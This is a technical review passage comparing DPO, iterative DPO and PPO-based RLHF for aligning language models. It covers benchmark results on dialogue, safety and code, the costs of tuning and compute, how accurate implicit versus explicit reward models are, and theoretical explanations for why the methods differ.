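Direct comparisons showed smaller differences. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO 42 times, preferred DPO 30 times, and judged 28 ties. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the methods were equally good. PPO beat iterative DPO 36 to 28. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29% over ordinary DPO and by 38% to 33% over iterative DPO.

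The second test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They began with a Llama 2 model trained on general instructions, then tried one fine-tuned further on safe responses from the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
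| DPO, from the general model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further fine-tuning | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, after one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO, from the general model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after further fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but ended up less helpful than ordinary DPO. When the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, ordinary DPO rose to 80.8% safe responses and a helpfulness score of 2.46, making it more helpful than iterative DPO but less safe. When they also removed pairs in which both responses were safe, the PPO model often refused to answer, and its helpfulness score fell to −8.04.

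Lambert wrote in mid-2024 that everyone was recommending variants of online DPO, but that this had not yet produced meaningfully better models.

### Programming problems

The largest gaps in favour of PPO are on code. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, on two collections of problems, APPS and CodeContests. For APPS, the figures below are the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten after checking them against the public tests.

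| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

These runs didn't use a learned reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 for an APPS program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the same tests determined the labels on the pairs for iterative DPO. The results are good evidence for reinforcement learning on code, but they don't show that a reward model fitted to preferences has the same advantage.

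The pairs may also have been a poor fit for DPO. On many APPS problems, none of the model's five programs was correct, so Xu and colleagues paired its incorrect programs with a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. For ordinary DPO on CodeContests, both programs came from the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. It scored zero, compared with 15.2% for the starting model, which looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do.

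PPO's advantage also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved with supervised fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases.

In Li's 2026 study of maths problems, online reinforcement learning also beat training on fixed pairs, but only on the easier set. On code, PPO kept a clear lead on competition-level problems, so difficulty alone does not predict which method will do better.

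### Tuning can reverse the order

Xu and colleagues put a lot of work into PPO, and it needed it. Their first version, with batches of 64, solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it had started from. Three changes rescued it:

- Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised the result to 38.1%.
- Larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, by averaging in its weights, raised it to 44.4%.

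DPO would have beaten that first version by a wide margin. Some early results in which PPO did badly may have had the same cause, including the sentiment task in the original DPO paper, where PPO lost even with a perfect reward.

Xu and colleagues did not give DPO the same treatment as PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate at one millionth and searched over batch sizes. They trained it for two passes on dialogue and one on code, because quality fell with more. They ran PPO for five passes on dialogue and 16 on code, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They describe no such selection for DPO, which is a serious omission because DPO often over-optimises before the end of a pass. However, they varied β for both methods on two tasks, and PPO stayed ahead at every value they tried.

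The starting model matters more for DPO than for PPO. With DPO, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 0.24% of APPS problems when training started from the pretrained model, and 12.8% when it started after supervised fine-tuning on such problems. With PPO, it solved 13.8% and 15.1% respectively. The gap after fine-tuning was 2.3 percentage points, but a developer who skipped that step would conclude that DPO does not work.

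### What the extra points cost

Ivison and colleagues needed about 9 hours to train the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with DPO. PPO took about 3 days, plus 10 hours for the reward model, or roughly nine times as long in total. They used either 128 or 256 of Google's TPUs for each run, so the ratio in total compute may be somewhat different. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

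Sampling 512 responses at once instead of 64 cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but it also lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, just above DPO's 61.0 on the same data. Sampling four responses to each prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, brought the score back up to 61.4 but took 32 hours.

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods on quality without matching the computation they used, and Tang and colleagues also chose not to make computation a main factor. But a developer with a fixed budget has to choose whether to spend money on PPO or on more or better preference pairs for DPO. The gain of 2.9 points from replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback suggests that buying data can be the better choice, at least for a developer whose data is still weak. For competition programming, where a program can check every answer, the results of Xu and colleagues favour spending the money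 on reinforcement learning.

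## Does the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy judge as well as a separate reward model?

PPO and iterative DPO both need a way to score new responses. DPO training already provides one, the implicit reward, which is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. If the implicit reward were as accurate as an explicit reward model, developers would not need to train a separate model. In most tests it is somewhat less accurate, mainly on responses unlike the training data, although it does better on some maths and code.

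Researchers usually measure this by ranking accuracy, the share of new preference pairs in which the scorer gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Only the order counts, so a scorer that puts the chosen response ahead by 0.01 does as well on that pair as one that puts it ahead by 5.

### DPO models on RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections. The Chat section mostly pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one. In Chat Hard, the worse answer often looks good but responds to a slightly different question. The Safety section tests whether a scorer prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous, but not when the request is harmless and only contains alarming words. The Reasoning section pairs correct maths or code with incorrect versions, and in the code pairs the two programs often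 differ by only a token or two. A fifth section, Prior Sets, takes about 17,000 pairs from the test sets of older preference datasets and counts for half as much as each of the others.

The table shows some results from mid-2024. The last column is the average of the first four sections.

| Model | Type of score | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Overall | Without Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
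| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | Explicit | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Starling-RM, 34 billion | Explicit | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Explicit | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12 billion | Implicit (DPO) | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Tülu 2, 70 billion | Implicit (DPO) | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
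| Zephyr, 7 billion | Implicit (DPO) | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 | 71.8 | 74.2 |

Explicit reward models took the top seven places overall. Much of their lead over the DPO models came from Prior Sets, where the DPO models did little better than guessing. Some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as those test sets, but Starling's reward model had not. Without Prior Sets, StableLM would move ahead of RM-Mistral, though the best explicit model would still lead by almost 10 points.

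These models differed in base model and training data, so the leaderboard cannot show how much of the gap is due to the type of score. ArmoRM, for example, was built on Llama 3, which was newer than the base models of Tülu 2 and Zephyr.

### The same pairs for both scorers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed that problem in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three small chat models both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, using the same preference pairs. They did this for each of three datasets (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback), then tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages the results over the three training sets.

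| Model | Own dataset, explicit | Own dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On familiar data, the reward implied by the DPO policy and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate. On other datasets, the explicit reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 percentage points on average. Further tests with the smaller Gemma model covered two kinds of unfamiliar data separately. The explicit reward model was more accurate both on news articles, after training on Reddit summaries, and on responses that a different language model wrote to familiar prompts.

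There were exceptions. When the smaller Gemma model was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit score on two of the five other datasets. It also led on RewardBench, 60.1% to 56.3%, mainly because of the Reasoning section. With the other two training sets, the explicit score led on RewardBench by 6 or 7 points.

*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests scorers on subtle errors and differences in style, gives the opposite result. It tested 13-billion-parameter models that Ivison and colleagues had trained on four of the datasets in their comparison of PPO and DPO. For the same training data, the DPO models ranked responses more accurately than the explicit reward models. Neither kind did well, as even the DPO models scored only between 57.5% and 62.1%. An explicit reward model's advantage therefore depends on the kind of response pair, so 3 points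 is not a reliable estimate for every use.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a DPO policy can label its own new responses, as the original DPO paper had suggested. They trained the smaller Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and one of the two scorers picked the best and worst.

Ordinary DPO had reached a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two rounds with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%, but two rounds with the implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%. Self-labelling therefore helped, but only about a quarter as much as using the explicit reward model. These results come from one small model and one benchmark, so the ratio could easily be different elsewhere.

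### How one update reaches a paraphrase

The gap is surprising because the two scorers can share a base model, training pairs and loss, and differ only in how they compute a score from the model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the gap to this difference.

An explicit reward model's scalar head reads the network's hidden representation of the whole response, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. Suppose training changes only the head. After one update on a preference pair, the score of any other response changes in proportion to

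h · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where h is that response's hidden representation and the other two belong to the training pair. A response whose representation resembles the chosen one's gains, even if the two have no words in common.

The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. An update raises the probabilities of the tokens in the chosen response and lowers those of the tokens in the rejected one. Because probabilities must sum to 1, other tokens can become less likely regardless of their meaning.

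An invented example shows the difference. A prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the training pair prefers "yes" to "no". Before training, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "nope" 10%. The hidden representations are (1, 1) for "yes", (−1, 1) for "no", (1, 0) for "certainly" and (−1, 0) for "nope", so the first number records agreement. The chosen representation minus the rejected one is (2, 0). A small update changes the scores in these proportions (the two columns use different scales):

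| Response | Role in training | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Chosen | +2 | +0.8 |
| no | Rejected | −2 | −1.2 |
| certainly | Not seen | +2 | −0.2 |
| nope | Not seen | −2 | −0.2 |

Both scorers have learned the training pair, but only the explicit one also scores "certainly" above "nope". The implicit reward lowers both words' scores by the same amount. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training responses stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. The explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

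In longer responses, every token of the training pair affects every token of the new response. The update tends to raise the new response's reward where it shares a token with the chosen response in a similar context, and to lower the reward where the two have different tokens that could have replaced each other. A paraphrase contains many such tokens, so training can reduce the reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one. The same token-level updates cause likelihood displacement.

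To test this, the researchers trained four small models on 80 prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were sentences such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were like "My judgement: no". The paraphrases included "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

Both scorers ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. The experiment trained all parameters, so the effect does not depend on fixed hidden representations. However, the test used only a handful of short responses, chosen to share as few telling words as possible, and ordinary responses overlap much more.

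### Does having to write responses make judging harder?

A rival explanation is that a DPO policy has two jobs. Raising the implicit reward of a correct response also makes the policy more likely to write it. If writing correct responses is harder than recognising them, the implicit reward might be harder to learn than a score that only has to recognise them. (Whether this can explain differences between the final policies is a separate question.)

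Razin and colleagues show that the argument fails for ranking accuracy, because the implicit reward measures a change in probability relative to the reference model. It can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct response, the policy could have only about a one-in-45-million chance, even though its implicit reward ranked the responses perfectly.

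The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a correct route as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

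On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. But when the DPO-trained policy generated one route for each network in the training and test sets, none were correct. The policy had learned to judge routes without learning to generate them, so the need to generate cannot by itself explain the gap.

The researchers also tested two smaller differences between the scorers. They changed the explicit reward model to use the hidden representations of all the response's tokens instead of only the last, and they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. Neither change eliminated the gap.

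### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, both as explicit reward models and as implicit ones. GPT-4.1 rewrote 200 test pairs with as little of the original wording as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. The other test sets covered maths and code, which the researchers treated as a change of subject. Three runs of each model gave 18 comparisons per test set. The researchers counted a difference of less than 1 point as a tie.

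| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit won | Tied | Implicit won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
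| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. Most of the gap already existed on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial gap to new test responses also differing in wording from the training ones, which is plausible. Still, the table supports this explanation based on wording less directly than the experiment with short answers does.

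The gap on the original pairs also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found the two scorers about equal on familiar data. The amount of training data may be one reason. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one or two passes, whereas Razin and colleagues used 2,000 pairs for five passes, until both scorers had almost memorised them. An explicit reward model's ability to generalise to different wording may matter more with so few examples.

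The strongest realistic evidence for the explanation comes from a second experiment, in which the same six models trained on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. Both scorers were about 97% accurate on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which cover the same subject in a different form, the explicit reward models scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The implicit reward had scored 73.7% on these pairs after training on general chat.

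On code, the implicit reward scored higher than the explicit reward model in both experiments, with 74.0% against 60.4% after training on maths. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Sensitivity to particular tokens may help on code, where a single wrong token can make a program incorrect. Results on RewardBench's maths pairs are harder to interpret because the chosen solutions are reference answers written by people and the rejected ones come from a model, so a scorer could do well or badly by reacting to style.

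The researchers repeated both experiments with a simple generative reward model, whose score is the probability a language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the response is correct. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on the original pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, much closer to the explicit reward model than to the implicit reward. Token probabilities can therefore give an accurate score, but it seems to matter whether they are the probabilities of a verdict on the response or of the response itself.

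### What ranking accuracy predicts

A more accurate scorer is useful only if it leads to better responses. In Interconnects, Lambert acknowledged doubts about whether RewardBench scores predicted results in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, and checked it against two uses of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts, most previously unreleased questions from real users, in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, the scorer must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The ties section has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scorer should rate all the correct colours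 above the wrong answers without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. The best scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The leading models were explicit reward models and language models acting as judges, not DPO policies scored by their implicit reward. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still used the benchmark in June 2026 to test language-model judges.

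The first use was best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

Accuracy mattered much less for PPO. The researchers trained the same Tülu model against 17 reward models. Its average score was 54.1 before training, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies about as good as the DPO one, and the best PPO policy was better. A mismatch did more harm than low accuracy. The policy was much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on a different kind of prompt, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark.

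A 3-point lead in accuracy, like the one Lin and colleagues measured, may therefore make little difference to PPO. It probably makes more difference when a scorer picks the best of several responses. Iterative DPO does this to build its pairs, which may be why the explicit reward model helped so much more in their experiment.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a scorer rates all of a policy's responses nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from in reinforcement learning and improves slowly. On the UltraFeedback test pairs, Razin and colleagues found that the average gap between the scores of two responses was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit reward models and 0.81 for the implicit reward. The wider gap is another reason to prefer an explicit score for reinforcement learning, though Razin and colleagues didn't train policies against the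 two scorers to measure the effect.

### Scoring a response step by step

The implicit reward's dependence on individual tokens can also be useful. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a developer can split the implicit reward into a score for each step of a solution. Suppose the three steps of a maths solution have log-ratios of +4, −6 and +1, and β is 0.1. Their rewards are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1, which total −0.1. The total shows only that the solution is slightly worse than average for its reference model, while the step scores point to the second step as the likely mistake.

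Scores of this kind are called implicit process rewards. Like PPO's value function, they help show which parts of a long response deserve credit. PRIME, for example, uses them this way for reasoning. Razin and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can also score steps if the developer applies its scalar head after each one. But a head trained only on complete responses has not been trained to score unfinished ones.

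Razin and colleagues tested only scores for complete responses, so their results do not show whether implicit process rewards work. The fall to 51.5% on differently presented maths is a reason for caution, because the way a policy writes solutions changes during training. Retraining the scorer on the policy's recent responses should reduce that problem, since it would then judge wording close to what it learned from. The results on code are more encouraging, as finding a faulty step also depends on small differences between similar texts.

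## Why can two methods with the same objective produce different models?

DPO and two-stage RLHF both aim for the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty, so in theory they should produce the same model. But in the controlled experiments of 2024, two-stage RLHF with PPO usually performed better than DPO. The methods are equivalent only under ideal conditions, and researchers have tried to explain the gap by relaxing those conditions.

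*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where the two methods must agree. The preference data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each method minimises its loss exactly. The reward model's class (the set of all functions that its network can express with different weights) contains the true reward, and the policy's class contains the best policy.

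Under these conditions, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the policy that maximises it. The same policy minimises the DPO loss, because its implicit reward matches the true reward.

### When a network cannot express the right answer

Shi and colleagues next still assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, but allow either the reward model class or the policy class to be too weak. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

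| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class too weak** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win, but they are equal if the classes match |

Small examples from their proofs show how this happens. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1.

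Suppose A and B both have a reward of 12 and C has a reward of 0. The best policy would divide nearly all its probability between A and B. But this policy's network forces the log-ratio for C to be halfway between the log-ratios for A and B, which can differ by at most 4. The policy can therefore raise A's log-ratio above C's only by pushing B's below C's.

In the preference data, A and B win equally often against each other, and both almost always beat C. DPO fits the policy to all of these comparisons. Any improvement in its prediction for A against C worsens its prediction for B against C, so the best compromise is to leave the policy unchanged. RLHF learns the true reward first, and its second stage scores only what the policy writes. The policy can therefore choose A most of the time and almost never B, which also makes C much rarer.

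Now suppose the policy can express any probabilities, but the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. The same compromise applies to the reward model, which gives all three responses equal scores. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise and returns the reference model, while DPO finds the best policy.

If both networks have the same limitation, RLHF and DPO fit the same set of possible rewards to the same data, so they end up with the same policy. Online DPO can beat both. Shi and colleagues show this with rewards of 24, 12 and 0. Their formulas give these probabilities:

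| What is too weak | Rewards of A, B and C | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 12, 12, 0 | DPO | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Policy | 12, 12, 0 | RLHF | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Reward model | 12, 12, 0 | RLHF | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward model | 12, 12, 0 | DPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 24, 12, 0 | DPO and RLHF | 59.2% | 13.0% | 27.8% |
| Both | 24, 12, 0 | Online DPO | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |

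Online DPO improves in the last example because the policy's own samples change the mix of pairs. As the policy moves towards A, it rarely draws B and C together, so that comparison holds it back less. Gopalan and colleagues found this dependence on how often each pair occurs.

New samples do not always help. In the example where only the policy is too weak, online DPO still returns the reference model, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates more like RLHF's.

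The last example also gives online DPO an advantage, because online DPO receives correct preference labels for all its new pairs, while RLHF keeps a reward model fitted to the old ones. RLHF might also improve if the reward model were refitted to new labels on the policy's responses.

When the reward model class and the policy class are both too weak and don't match, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one of the proofs, RLHF does worse because its reward model can express a reward that fits the data better, but the difference is below 0.00001 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. These results prove that gaps can exist but give little indication of their size in a real model.

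Shi and colleagues also ran small tests with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scalar head. RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts. In the weak-policy test, though, RLHF used the true reward, which developers working from human preferences don't have.

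They also cite the sentiment experiment from the original DPO paper as a case where DPO won because PPO's reward model was weak. That explanation is doubtful because DPO also beat PPO runs that used the true reward.

### The policy has a harder target than the reward model

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has more to learn. In a large laboratory, the reward model might seem more likely to be too weak because it can be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model, for instance, was far smaller than its largest policy.

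A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the best policy's probability for a token depends on where that token is likely to lead. The value of a token is

q = β · log( average of exp( r / β ) )

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model would complete the response. Suppose β is 1 and an opening word can lead to a good ending with a reward of 2 or a bad one with a reward of 0. If the reference model would write the good ending half the time, q is 1.43. If it would do so only a tenth of the time, q is 0.49. The reward function is the same in both cases, but DPO has to fit a different target.

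This can make DPO need more data even when both networks can express the right answer. Suppose a network computes d features of a response and the true reward depends on only k of them. Shi and colleagues measure a scorer's error by comparing its reward gaps with the true ones, squaring the differences and averaging them over the n training pairs. In their example, DPO's error is of order

d / n

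while a reward model restricted to k non-zero weights can reduce its error to the order of

k · log d / n

The number of features, d, is often in the thousands. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. If d is 10,000 and k is 10, k · log d is about 92, so DPO's error is about 100 times as large, ignoring constants.

This result comes from a very special case. Every response has two tokens, and in the training pairs the second token always copies the first. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their correct values and choose its features to include a pattern involving many features of the first token. The reward model can use that pattern directly, but it cancels out in the policy because the probabilities of the possible second tokens must add up to 1. DPO must therefore learn the whole pattern in the first token's weights.

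The factor of 100 also depends on how the developer fits the reward model. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not limit the number of non-zero weights, and its standard error guarantee is also of order d/n. The estimator with the better rate has to find the right k features, and there are about 10^33 ways to choose 10 features from 10,000. A practical alternative penalises large weights, but its guarantee is weaker, of order √(k · log d / n).

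The proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies only with at least about d² · log d pairs, which is nearly a billion when d is 10,000. With that many pairs, the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's, so the theorem proves an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

Real rewards may also depend on more features than the example assumes. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao, He and Gastpar in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At those proportions, with 10,000 features, DPO's error under the formulas would be only about 1.4 to 2.6 times that of the sparse reward model.

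In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a GPT-2 reward model learned more efficiently than DPO's implicit reward, on labels for safety and for general quality. This supports the idea that explicit rewards are easier to learn, although the test could not show whether sparsity was the reason.

### What the data must cover

The classes can be adequate and the policy can still go wrong on responses that the preference pairs leave out. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study this through coverage, which describes how well the responses in a dataset represent those a policy might write. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and look at the ratio

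π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If this ratio never exceeds a constant C, a reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is at most C times its average squared error on the reference model's responses. If C is small, a reward model that is accurate on the dataset will also be fairly accurate on the policy's responses.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no guarantee of reaching the best policy without global coverage, which requires a single coverage constant C to hold for every possible policy. RLHF needs only local coverage, which requires C to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

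Global coverage is extremely hard to satisfy because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that always writes the reference model's least likely response. C must therefore be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10^-470. This makes C at least 10^470, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

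RLHF doesn't need its preference data to cover as many of the possible responses as DPO does, because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts to produce responses that the reference model would almost never produce, the penalty rises. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from the reference model in KL divergence, although DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

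Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million, and no training pair includes it. A reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above every other response. With β at 1, the best policy for that reward makes the response about 148 times as likely, which raises its probability to only 0.015%. The DPO loss for this prompt does not involve the response, so it sets no limit on the response's probability.

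However, this protection depends on β. With β at 0.1, the same 5-point error would make the bad response almost certain under RLHF. Local coverage can also be poor. A policy with a KL divergence of only 5 from the reference model can write one response half the time, even if the reference model is tens of thousands of times less likely to write it. Online training therefore reduces the need for coverage but does not remove it, and over-optimisation remains possible.

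Song and colleagues used this analysis to design HyPO, which has no reward model. It keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs but adds a KL penalty estimated from new, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summarisation, GPT-4 rated HyPO's summaries above DPO's, and HyPO stayed closer to the reference model. HyPO also did better on general chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. At least part of DPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from lacking this penalty rather than a reward model.

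The same analysis suggests that likelihood displacement, which here means lowering the probability of both responses in a pair, can be useful when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, provided the network generalises well enough to move that probability to better ones. If it does not, DPO can make bad responses more likely.

### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

A reward model fitted to preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Sampling from the policy produces new text but no new human judgements. It is therefore surprising that training on the reward model's scores works better than training on the pairs themselves.

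*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. This holds for any dataset, however small or unrepresentative, as long as both methods optimise exactly and the policy class contains the solution.

In practice they still found a gap. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, whether they used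 all the preference data or only part of it. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO.

They then considered several existing explanations:

| Possible explanation | Main objection from Swamy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Fresh responses are useful in themselves | A scorer trained on the old pairs labels them, so they add no information |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | The gap remained when both kinds of training used the same regularisation |
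| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the online data with new prompts barely raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the pairs came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, so that difference needs explaining first |

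The objection to fresh responses is an untested argument, and not a very convincing one, because two datasets can contain the same information while one is much easier for a network to learn from. The objection on regularisation is stronger. The researchers note that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, has not fully closed the gap with online methods. They accept that coverage contributes to the gap but deny that it explains all of it.

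One proposed explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

If good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that does best under that rule. The two stages therefore search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all the policies its network can express. With limited data, the smaller search is less likely to produce a policy that fits the pairs but writes badly.

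Swamy and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training restricted to this smaller set of policies would give the same result as RLHF, if the network can express the solutions. The only convenient way they know to impose the restriction is to fit a reward model first. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, but this does not simplify the problem because the implicit reward has to include the value of every possible continuation, the same difficulty that Shi and colleagues identify.

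The explanation also assumes that a reward model as large as the policy will learn a simple function if one fits the data, although it could in principle learn one as complicated as the policy's. Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that large networks tend to learn simple functions in such cases, without needing more examples than a small network would. In their summarisation task, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one as large as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is relatively simple.

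### Two attempts to remove the gap

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

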